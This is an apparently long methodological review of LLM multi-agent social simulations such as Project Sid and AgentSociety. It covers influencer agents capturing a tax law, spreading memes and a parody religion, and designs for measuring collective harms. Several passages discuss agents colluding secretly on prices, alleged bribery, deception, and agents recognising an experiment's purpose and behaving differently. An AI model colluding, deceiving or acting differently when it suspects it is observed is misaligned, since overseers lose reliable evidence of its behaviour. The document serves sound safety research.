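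To study an unsafe norm, a team could campaign for ignoring evacuation orders, since residents decide for themselves whether to travel. Campaigning for driving through red lights would be less feasible because the traffic simulator makes everyone obey the signals. One day without campaigning is also too short to show that a norm has taken hold. If residents kept taking the bus for a month after the campaign ended, and newcomers who had never seen the posters copied them, the norm would no longer depend on the campaign.

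### Three persuaders and a tax law

Altera's taxation experiment comes closest to showing how a small group can change an institution. The society in *Project Sid* consisted of 25 constituents who paid taxes and voted, three influencers who campaigned either for or against taxation, and an Election Manager in a remote place. Each run lasted 20 minutes and proceeded as follows:

1. For the first ten minutes, the constitution set the tax at 20% of an agent's inventory. This period had five tax seasons.
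2. After five minutes, the constituents and the influencers commented on the constitution.
3. A minute later, the Election Manager turned the comments into amendments.
4. After seven minutes, the constituents voted, and a minute later the manager had counted the votes and added the successful amendments.
5. After ten minutes, all agents received the new constitution. Five more tax seasons followed.

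In one run with anti-tax influencers, the amended constitution lowered the tax to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from about 20% to 9%. The confidence interval that Altera gives for this run describes the variation among its 25 constituents, so it doesn't tell us how much the result would vary if the experiment were repeated. But Altera also ran each combination of conditions four times, 24 runs in all:

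| Condition | With anti-tax influencers | With pro-tax influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Full PIANO architecture, constitution open to amendment | Payments fell | Payments rose |
| Full architecture, constitution frozen | No change | No change |
| Reduced architecture, constitution open to amendment | Payments rose | Payments rose |

The runs with a frozen constitution are the most useful. The influencers campaigned as before, but Altera did not let the amendments take effect, and the constituents went on paying the same share in tax. The influencers therefore had to change the law to change what constituents paid, because campaigning alone did not lead them to evade taxes.

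The constituents' obedience is remarkable because nobody enforced the law. Altera left out police to keep the experiment simple, although in several runs a guard decided to watch over the chests. Mitchell (2025), in *'Digital humans' in a virtual world*, asked Altera's founder, Robert Yang, whether the company programs its agents to be pro-social. Yang confirmed that Altera prompts them to be, and said that the idea of following a law comes from the language model's common sense. The agents were thus inclined to respect the law before the society began. Their obedience also makes the constitution a more valuable target than it would be among people who evade taxes, since whoever wins a vote to change the text changes everyone's behaviour.

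The reduced architecture kept only memory, the Cognitive Controller and the skills for acting in the game. Because payments rose whichever side the influencers were on, Altera concludes that the missing modules are necessary for influence to spread. This is plausible because they included the social modules. But Altera also removed the modules for goals and for checking the results of actions, so we can't tell which of the missing modules mattered. Nor does Altera explain why payments rose. Perhaps the agents asked for higher taxes when nobody could influence them, or became worse at working out what they owed.

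The new tax rate has a more obvious origin. In Altera's published example, the prompt for an anti-tax influencer called Thorin describes 20% as "incredibly high" and sets the right rate at around 5–10%. A pro-tax influencer's prompt sets it at at least 25%. The 5–10% range later appears in the law. It came from the experimenters' configuration file and reached the law through the political process, but the constituents did not arrive at it by bargaining or by working out how much the village needed.

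This could have happened with hardly any persuasion. The influencers also submitted comments to the Election Manager, which was instructed to produce amendments reflecting "all thought processes and opinions", so Thorin's figure could have reached the ballot through his own comment. The constituents still had to approve it, but taxpayers may well vote for a lower tax without encouragement. Altera reports that the constituents' comments and votes shifted towards the influencers' position, and the difference between the pro-tax and anti-tax runs supports this. However, every run had three influencers on the same side, so we don't know how the constituents would have voted without influencers.

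This result only partly fits the definition of institutional capture, which in political science usually means that a small group bends a public institution to its own advantage, at the expense of the people the institution should serve. Three of the 28 agents helped to change a law for everybody, so a small group did influence an institution. But the experiment doesn't show that they gained at others' expense. A lower tax rate benefits all taxpayers, and Altera measured how much went into the community chest, not whether anyone suffered when less went in.

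A small change would make the experiment a better model of capture. Thorin's prompt describes him as a warrior, and he starts with 20 emeralds and 20 iron ingots. Altera could have told him to campaign for a law that exempts warriors from tax and makes farmers pay more. If the farmers voted for it, they would be acting against their own interests, a familiar problem in human politics. Varying the number of influencers from zero to six, and adding some who argue for the other side, would show how many it takes to persuade the farmers.

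### Memes that may not have spread

Altera studied culture in a single run of 500 agents that lasted two and a half hours. About 200 lived in six towns and 300 in the countryside. Altera looked for memes, meaning recurring ideas such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation". According to the methods section of *Project Sid*, a language model summarised the agents' goals and produced a list of topics, and the researchers then searched each agent's goals for matching keywords.

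Agents in the towns produced more memes per head than agents in the countryside. Environmental themes were popular in Woodhaven, and pranks were popular in Clearwater. Altera concludes that memes need a certain population density to spread. The difference between town and country fits this conclusion, but it could also arise without any copying, because agents who rarely meet anyone have fewer occasions to plan something like a dance.

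Woodhaven's interest in the environment may not have spread from agent to agent either. Every agent's memory contained the names and surroundings of the six towns, and Woodhaven lies in a forest. The town's name and setting might lead an agent to plant trees even if it never met a neighbour. Altera could have tested this by renaming the towns or swapping their inhabitants before the run.

The first two topics on the published list of memes are the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster and pasta-themed gatherings, both of which probably originated with priests whom Altera had placed in the world. The last is "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", an error that made agents rely too much on one resource. If many agents have the same bug, a keyword search can make it look like a meme that spread among them. This would be a serious confusion in research on harm, because a self-destructive habit that agents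 learn from one another needs a different remedy from one caused by their shared software.

### A religion with assigned priests

Pastafarianism is a parody religion whose followers worship the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Altera made 20 agents Pastafarian priests and placed them all in the town of Meadowbrook. Each town started with 33 agents, so if the priests were among the 33, they outnumbered everybody else in Meadowbrook. The published example of a priest's prompt describes someone who "cannot help" inviting others to join and has a talent for adapting the message to their interests. The priests' zeal therefore came from their prompts, and only the response of the other 480 agents could have emerged from the simulated society.

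Altera measured that response by searching the agents' speech for keywords. It counted an agent who said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and one who said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect convert. Both groups grew steadily and had not levelled off after two hours. The area within earshot of the converts also grew as priests and converts travelled to other towns.

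Speech is a poor measure of belief. An agent that said "Please stop telling me about the Spaghetti Monster" would count as a direct convert, and one that invited others to a spaghetti dinner would count as an indirect convert. Agents could also only move up the scale, so one that joined the church, regretted it and warned others would still count as a convert at the end of the run.

With these rules, the number of converts can never fall, and it can rise even if the religion has no success at all. Suppose none of the 480 ordinary agents ever becomes a believer, but each has a 0.5% chance per minute of using one of the keywords for the first time, perhaps when declining an invitation. After 150 minutes, the expected number of "converts" is

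480 × (1 − 0.995^150) ≈ 254

The curve would rise for the whole run without levelling off. Altera also observed that some agents used the direct keywords frequently after first mentioning them. This is better evidence, since a person who only wants to be left alone has little reason to keep bringing up the subject. Asking all agents about their beliefs every half hour, and letting them leave the church, would provide even better evidence.

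Altera also recorded which agents had exposed each convert to the keywords before the conversion. These records are valuable for research on misinformation because they can show whether a claim depends on its original sources. Removing the 20 priests would stop the religion if they had converted everybody personally, but it could continue without them if converts recruited further converts. A run in which the priests disappear after an hour would test this.

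In his conversation with Mitchell, Yang asked whether it is good for a society if one person can convince everybody of an idea, since the idea could be misinformation. Altera's measures can't be used to judge this, because a false rumour that reached all 500 agents would get the highest possible score for cultural transmission. The religion may also be a poor model of how falsehoods such as a claim that a well is poisoned would spread. Pastafarianism is a joke that the base model learned in training, and agents may have joined in because pasta parties sounded like fun.

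Yang's favourite story shows what the agents could add to their instructions. During one of Altera's daily test runs, a colleague entered the game and found torches all over the ground. The team traced them to a search for missing villagers. The mayor wanted to send out a search party and told his son, who had recently converted to Pastafarianism. The son combined the search with a religious event and persuaded others to plant torches to guide the lost villagers home. Altera had told the priest to spread his religion and the mayor to run the town, but nobody had told any agent to combine a search with a religious event.

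A harmful equivalent would be just as hard to predict from the prompts. If the son had persuaded the town to blame the disappearance on unbelievers, the agents would have come up with the persecution themselves, even though Altera had given the priest his zeal. Yang also told Mitchell that repeated runs turn out "pretty different", so we can't estimate from one run how often a pasta party or a persecution would happen.

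### Did the priests bribe anyone?

Some press coverage made Project Sid sound more sinister. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* claims that "crooked priests" bribed other townsfolk to gain an unfair advantage. The article gives no source for this and presents it as something the agents did on their own.

Altera's technical report, *Project Sid*, describes priests who talk, travel and convert others, but it doesn't mention bribery. Neither does Yang's interview or Altera's general introduction, *What is Project Sid?* The bribery story may come from other publicity material, and something like it may have happened in a run that Altera didn't analyse in its report, but without a log of the exchange it is only an anecdote.

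Even with a log, it might be hard to tell whether a priest bribed someone to convert. The priest in Altera's published example starts with 16 diamonds, so he has the means to bribe someone. An ordinary agent in another example also has 16 diamonds, which suggests that Altera did not equip the priests specially. As with Charlie's iron in the vote-buying example, the log would have to include the priest's offer of a diamond in return for conversion as well as the gift itself.

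Altera's introduction does describe a collective failure. In one scenario, a queen delegates tasks such as making an iron pickaxe to managers, who pass them on to workers. If one agent communicates badly, the actions of the agents below it drift further and further from the queen's original goal. This is closer to an emergent harm than the bribery story is, because no agent needs a bad motive. Altera gives no figures for how often it happened or how much work the group lost.

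The introduction to Project Sid describes two kinds of conversation that Altera built into its agents. In some contexts their speech has to match their actions and intentions, and in others they may chat about ideas "detached from reality". This makes small talk and religion possible, but it also makes deception harder to identify, because an agent that describes a miracle that never happened may be lying, joking or chatting freely as its designers intended.

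### Has anyone else repeated these experiments?

Both systems seem to lack independent replications. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no clearly independent study that used either version of AgentSociety, or a reconstruction of PIANO, to measure misinformation, collusion, conflict or unsafe norms. Less prominent studies may exist.

In AgentSociety's documentation, Piao and colleagues list five further works based on the platform. One simulates how American attitudes towards China have changed, which is at least related to international conflict. Others concern the simulator's performance or the design of its agents. Yong Li, who leads the AgentSociety team, co-authored all five. This is normal for a young research platform, but it means that the people who evaluate the simulator are mostly the people who built it.

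*CAMO* (2026) uses the polarization experiment and the one on inflammatory messages as test cases for a method that automatically finds which individual behaviours cause a collective outcome. For comparison, a language model reads only a description of the simulator and the outcome, and guesses the causes in one attempt. Researchers could use the same comparison to check their own simulations. If a model can predict from the setup alone that like-minded messages will polarize the citizens, the experimenters may have learned little by running the simulation.

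AgentSociety and Project Sid present different obstacles to replication. AgentSociety's city simulator is public, so another group could repeat the gun-control experiment with a stated number of citizens, 20 runs and several base models. If the group couldn't obtain the original persuasive messages, it would have to write its own, which would be useful because it would help show whether the result depends on one set of messages.

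PIANO is harder to rebuild because an outsider would have to guess how several of its modules work and what the filter lets through. If the rebuilt version behaved differently, nobody could tell whether the error was in the original result or in the copy.

The political half of the taxation experiment, however, does not need PIANO or Minecraft. Altera published the prompts for the whole procedure, along with examples of the influencers' instructions. A researcher could let 28 simple agents talk in a chat room for a few minutes and then run the election. In half of the runs, the Election Manager would not see the influencers' comments. If "5–10%" still appeared in the constitution in those runs, the other villagers must have picked it up and passed it on.

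## Which harms each design can reveal, and how to rule out artefacts

Rerunning the tax vote would take little more than a chat room and a ballot, but studying other collective harms requires more from the simulator. Sellers need private messages to collude in secret, and a rumour can only spread widely if there are more than a handful of agents.

### Five harms and what they need

For each harm, the table lists what an experiment needs, the best starting point, and what that starting point still lacks. The population figures are rough minimums, and a later part of this section explains why they are unreliable.

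| Harm | What the experiment needs | Rough minimum of agents | Best starting point | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret collusion | A private channel that the researcher can read, exact prices and profits, a record of each agent's reasoning | 3, so that two have somebody to deceive | Concordia with a coded market | The private channel, and runs without it |
| Exhaustion of a shared resource | An exact stock and a fixed rule for competing requests | 5 | Concordia with a coded stock, or the commons game in AgentSociety 2 | Different orders of action, and a setting that the model won't recognise |
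| Cascades of false or inflammatory messages | Realistic timing, a limited number of contacts, a record of who told whom | Hundreds | AgentSociety's city (version 1) | Claims that are known to be true or false, a measure of belief, different round lengths |
| Capture of a collective rule by a minority | Secret ballots, a rule that agents can disobey, a record of who gains | About 30 | Concordia, with the prompts from Altera's tax vote | Groups with opposing interests, and runs without campaigners |
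| Correlated error among agents with one base model | Questions with known answers, agents tested alone, more than one model | 2 to 10,000, depending on the model and the question | A simple game outside all three frameworks | Mixed populations, then a richer world |

AgentSociety is less suitable for collusion because formulas set its firms' prices. The last two rows need more explanation.

Minecraft supplied neither the constitution nor the vote in Project Sid, so a researcher can use Altera's published prompts to move both to Concordia and study the capture of a rule there. The town council could be an entity, since Vezhnevets and colleagues note that an entity can represent a government agency or a court, with components for its ledgers or proceedings. Code would count the ballots and track the income of farmers and warriors separately, which would show whether the warriors gained at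 the farmers' expense.

The Minecraft version let agents refuse to pay the tax, and this is worth copying in Concordia. If Concordia's code deducted the tax automatically, every agent would have to comply with whatever rule won the vote, so the experiment could not show whether agents obey a rule that a minority has distorted.

In the table, the recommended starting point for correlated error is outside all three frameworks, because much of the problem is visible without simulating a society. Suppose ten agents check a fake invoice, and each has a 10% chance of missing that it is fake. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it one time in ten billion. If they share a base model and its blind spots, so that they all miss the same fakes, all ten miss it 10% of the time. If five agents use one model and five use another, and the two models' blind spots are unrelated, all ten miss it 1%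 of the time.

A developer could find such a blind spot by testing one agent often enough, so it isn't an emergent harm as defined earlier. The harm is emergent if interaction makes the error more common or creates a new one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found both in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if the words match. Each agent remembers only its recent encounters, and nobody asks the group to agree, yet the group nearly always settles on one word.

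With 24 agents and 1,000 runs per condition, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had. In other cases, agents with no individual preference developed one as a group, or the group settled on the word that its members had initially disfavoured. Single agents had almost the same attitude to "her" and "his" whichever model they used, but groups running on Qwen or Phi settled on "her", while those on GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

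Testing agents individually would not have revealed these differences. But each of Flint and colleagues' groups used a single model, so the results don't show whether mixing models would help. AgentSociety might allow a large-scale test of this, because each agent group has its own connection to a model service and could presumably use a different model. The researcher would have to assign citizens to groups at random. Otherwise, a difference between two neighbourhoods could be mistaken for a difference between two models.

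### What an experimenter can change and record

Researchers can intervene in AgentSociety by configuring citizens before a run, changing their state during it, or sending them a message such as a hurricane warning. For research on harm, a message usually introduces the fewest artefacts. It enters the citizen's memory as other events do, and the researcher can trace its effects from there. Changing a citizen's mood directly can leave it furious with no memory that explains why. The language model may then generate a false explanation, which becomes an unintended rumour if the citizen repeats it to others.

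AgentSociety also stores profiles, changing states, thoughts, conversations and survey answers in local files or a database. Researchers can use these records to reconstruct who told whom about a rumour. The records are less helpful for explaining why a citizen passed it on, because recorded thoughts, like the reasons agents give in interviews, don't prove a motive.

Concordia's swappable components and detailed logs give the researcher finer control over individual decisions. If two merchants fix prices, the researcher can remove one merchant's memory of their private chat, repeat the decision from the same point, and see whether the price drops. The same method works on the Game Master's components.

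In PIANO, the useful place to intervene is the filter in front of the Cognitive Controller. Altera could keep the social-awareness module running but block its output to the controller, which is a more precise test than removing the module. If an agent then stopped favouring its friends, the controller must have been using the information about who liked the agent. Outsiders don't have the code, so only Altera's successor company can run this test.

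### Can an interview disturb the run?

AgentSociety lets researchers interview citizens during a run, and Piao and colleagues say that a citizen can answer without interrupting what it is doing. But the interview can still affect the citizen's memory. If a researcher asks a shopkeeper whether she has ever thought of agreeing on prices with her competitors, and the question stays in her memory, she may think of it the next morning. The safest arrangement would keep questions and answers out of any memory that could be included in a later prompt.

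Surveys carry a similar risk even if every question is neutral. The voters in Storhampton stated their voting intention 48 times in a simulated day. People tend to stick to positions they have publicly committed to, and agents that can see their earlier answers may do the same. Interviews also use the model service, so in an asynchronous run, questioning 500 agents at once could delay other requests enough to change which agents act first.

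In Concordia, a researcher can save the simulation, interview a copy and throw the copy away, so the original agents never learn of the interview. Where copying isn't possible, researchers should skip the interviews in half of the runs. Interviewing only half of the agents in each run would be a poor substitute, because they may talk to the others.

The answers are limited evidence in any case, and the prices are better evidence. *Social Science Meets LLMs* (2024) describes earlier research in which an agent could choose "extraverted" on a personality test and then behave more like an introvert in conversation. Likewise, a merchant may collude and deny it, or make up a confession to give the interviewer a good story.

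### Controls for the four design choices

Once a harm appears, the researcher can change one part of the design at a time and see whether the harm recurs. Cost has two rows in the table because it affects both the choice of base model and the population size.

| Design choice | Control | If the harm remains | If the harm disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Give the Game Master another model, or code the rule | The agents' choices probably cause it | The narration contributed, or the new rule blocks the harmful action |
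| Decision | Remove one cognitive module | The harm doesn't depend on that module | The module, or the information it supplied, is necessary in this architecture |
| Order of action | Shuffle the turns, or resolve all actions together | Order may still determine who suffers | The finding applies only to systems with similar timing |
| Cost: base model | Run model A, model B and a mixture | It is not peculiar to one model | The harm may be a habit of the original model |
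| Cost: population | Change the number of agents but keep the contacts per agent constant | It doesn't depend on that change in size | Size matters, or the run was too short for the new population |

To interpret the first control, the researcher has to count attempts as well as outcomes. Suppose bribes succeed in eight of 20 small-town elections with one Game Master and in one of 20 with another. If Charlie offered money equally often in both, the difference came from the Game Master. If he stopped offering it under the second Game Master, he may have learned from its descriptions that bribery doesn't work. His behaviour would then have really changed, but in response to an artificial world. Giving both Game Masters the same list of attempts would separate the two explanations.

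Removing a module also shortens the prompt, which can speed up the agent's replies. To control for this, the researcher can replace the module's output with a placebo, neutral text of the same length. If the harm disappears with the placebo too, the shorter prompt does not explain why it disappeared.

A researcher who mixes two models in one population also needs to run a population of each model alone for comparison. If the sellers collude only when all of them run on model A, the cause could be a tendency of model A or the ability of its copies to predict one another. Replacing one of these sellers with a seller on model B would help distinguish the two explanations. If the remaining copies of A still collude but exclude the seller on model B, their ability to recognise a copy is probably part of the cause.

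Testing every combination of two Game Masters, two orders of action, a module present or absent, three mixtures of models and two population sizes takes 48 conditions, or 960 runs at 20 runs each. Changing one thing at a time from a common baseline takes only seven conditions and 140 runs, but it can miss a harm that needs two changes at once, such as a cartel that forms only when sellers share a model and also act simultaneously.

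Twenty runs per condition are also too few to show what causes rare harms. Suppose a harm appears in two of the 20 baseline runs and in none of the 20 runs without a module. This is weak evidence that the module causes the harm, because if chance alone distributed two harmful runs among the 40, both would fall in the same condition almost half the time.

### One large run or twenty small ones

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies and found that most relied on a single run, which they link to cost. In their example, 100 agents each have ten interactions per step for 100 steps, with 100 tokens in and 100 out each time. One run takes 100,000 calls and costs $5 at OpenAI's lowest price of June 2025. Varying two settings over ten values each, with ten repetitions of each combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs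 $5,000. With a stronger model, each run costs $100. They put the cost of the 1,000 runs with that model at half a million dollars, but at $100 each the total is $100,000.

By their own figures, repeating a run 20 times with the cheap model costs $100, so expense doesn't fully explain why so few researchers do it. Expense does force them to choose between more runs and more agents. If every run has the same number of steps, one run of 500 agents uses as many agent-steps as twenty runs of 25. Which is more likely to reveal a harm depends on how the harm arises.

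Suppose first that it arises in 10% of runs whatever the population. A single run reveals it with a probability of 10%. The probability of seeing it at least once in twenty runs is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

or 88%. Other harms need a crowd. If a panic can only start among at least 200 agents, the small runs will never show it, however many there are.

Some harms can also start with any one agent, independently of the others. For example, one careless agent might delete a file that everybody needs. If this happens in 10% of runs with 25 agents, it will happen in 88% of runs with 500, because twenty times as many agents could make the mistake.

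| | One run of 500 | Twenty runs of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a harm that arises in 10% of runs of any size | 10% | 88% |
| Chance of seeing a harm that any one agent can start | 88% | 88% |
| Chance of seeing a harm that needs 200 agents and then arises in 10% of runs | 10% | 0% |
| Pairs of agents who could interact | 124,750 | 6,000 |

The second row of figures is a benchmark for claims about scale. A harm may be much more common among 500 agents than among 25 simply because it had more opportunities to start. Only a rise beyond the 88% expected from those extra opportunities would suggest that size itself makes the harm more likely.

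The budgets are also only approximately equal. A large run can require far more computation than twenty small ones if a Game Master informs every observer separately, because the large run has more pairs of agents.

### Why 500 agents are not 500 observations

The 500 agents in one large run are not 500 independent observations, because they influence one another. If an early message persuades a popular agent, who persuades 200 others, those 200 conversions all result from one event. In a second run, the popular agent might not read the message.

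Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which they meet when they interview several people from the same household or school. The effective number of independent observations in a group of N is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how much more alike two members of the same group are than two members of different groups. It is 0 if membership makes no difference and 1 if all members of a group are identical. With ρ = 0.05, a fairly weak resemblance, 500 agents in one run count as about 19 independent observations. Twenty runs of 25 count as about 227. A researcher also can't estimate ρ from a single run, because that requires comparing agents from different runs.

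Even this correction applies only to outcomes measured for each agent, such as its beliefs. Whether a fishery collapses is an outcome of the whole run, so each run gives only one observation. If the fishery survives one run, the researcher has learned very little about how often it would collapse. If it survives all of twenty runs, the collapse rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

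A sensible plan is to begin with many small runs to find errors and compare controls, then increase the population in steps. A few runs at each size would show whether the harm becomes more or less frequent as the population grows, before the researcher pays for a run with 500 agents.

### When the size of the group changes the outcome

There is now some evidence on how much population size matters, at least in simple games. In Flint and colleagues' naming game, small groups were unpredictable because a few early choices could lead everyone to adopt either word. As the group grew, one word won more often, until it won every time. In one case, GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown, and in 72%, 98% and 100% at successively larger sizes.

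The outcome became certain at population sizes ranging from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". No single population size is therefore large enough for every question, and the minimums in the table of harms are only starting points.

The results also complicate the budget problem, because small runs can exaggerate harms as well as miss them. If "White" were the harmful outcome, it would appear in over a third of the small runs and in none of the largest, so a researcher who studied only small groups would warn of a harm that a large deployment would not produce.

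*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents with three models: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. The researchers measured how likely an agent was to choose an opinion, given how many others held it, and separated the pull of the majority from the model's own leaning towards one of the two opinions. In larger groups, the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the model's own leaning tended to weaken. The researchers concluded that large groups are at least as vulnerable to collective misalignment as their standard group of 50.

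In both studies, testing one agent was a poor way to predict how a group would behave. But neither study simulates much of a society, because the agents only choose between two options and have no money, neighbours or jobs. In a town where each agent knows eight people, adding a thousand strangers may change behaviour much less than it would in these studies.

Flint and colleagues' method for reaching large populations has the same limit. They got the model's probability for each word given every possible memory in advance, and their program then drew from these stored probabilities instead of calling the model at every turn. They checked that the results closely matched those from groups that called the model at every turn. The method works because the memories are simple. If an agent remembers its own and its partner's choice from five encounters, there are 4^5, or 1,024, possible full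 memories. An AgentSociety citizen's memory of one morning has too many possible versions to list.

### Do the results carry over to people?

A harm can persist under every control above and still be peculiar to language models. Larooij and Törnberg make the strongest case for doubting that such simulations teach us about human society. They argue that researchers came to trust traditional agent-based models either because the models matched detailed data about real people or because they were so simple that anyone could see how they worked. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which segregation results from simple preferences about neighbours, is an example of the second kind. Simulations with language models are too complex to be transparent, and researchers have rarely matched them rigorously to data. Larooij and Törnberg write that these simulations currently appear to contribute "neither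 theoretical insights nor empirical findings".

A review of 35 studies found that 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether the simulation seemed right, sometimes made by another language model. The review places Project Sid among the studies that argue from a general similarity to human behaviour without a rigorous benchmark. It also argues that matching a well-known social pattern isn't enough to validate a simulation, because descriptions of the pattern may have been in the model's training data. AgentSociety's polarized citizens could be an example, since echo chambers are a popular subject in the literature.

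*The PIMMUR Principles* helps estimate how serious this problem is. The auditors gave six current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from the studies they audited and asked what each simulation was for. The models were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in a pilot with older models and fewer studies. For studies of public goods and shared resources, the figure was about 91%. An agent in a simulated fishery may therefore behave well because it recognises the simulation's purpose.

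An agent that can identify an experiment when asked may not think about it while playing a fisherman, so these figures don't show how often recognition changed an agent's behaviour. The auditors got more direct evidence by repeating five experiments under stricter conditions. Reported effects often vanished or reversed, including the gradual decay of a message as agents pass it on. For the fishery, a researcher could present the same arithmetic as an unfamiliar problem, such as several laboratories sharing a culture of slow-growing cells. If agents preserve the fish but exhaust the cells, their restraint probably came from recognising the fishery.

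Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic and regard the problems as solvable. Their paper answers much of the same criticism that Larooij and Törnberg make, though not as a direct reply, and cites results that compare models with real people. In the largest test, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the effects of 70 survey experiments, after an adjustment for measurement error, while ordinary people predicted 84%. In another study, agents built from long interviews with 1,052 Americans predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

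These results are good evidence that a model can predict how individuals answer a questionnaire, but little evidence of what happens when a thousand such agents talk to one another for a week, because small errors in each agent could cancel out or build up. Anthis and colleagues don't claim otherwise. For now they recommend simulations for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where overlooking an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm. Larooij and Törnberg similarly suggest that the method may be most useful for early theorizing. The two groups disagree about whether better models and prompts will make it useful for more than that.

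Anthis and colleagues also list weaknesses directly relevant to these harms. Models tend to be too agreeable, which may also have affected the gun-control experiment, and GPT-4 trusted other players more than people do. Small changes in a prompt can change the answers greatly. As one remedy, they suggest asking the model to predict, as an expert would, what a person would do, instead of telling it to be that person. Running an experiment both ways would be an easy test of whether its result depends on the wording.

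A clear example of a lack of variety is a game in which two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent gets 20 extra points. People give many different answers, with a median of 17, while the language models tested almost always said 19 or 20. In a study of human traders, that uniformity is an artefact, and a market crash caused by it would not be evidence about people. If the study is about AI traders running on the same model, the uniformity is real, and the crash is the kind of harm the simulation should reveal.
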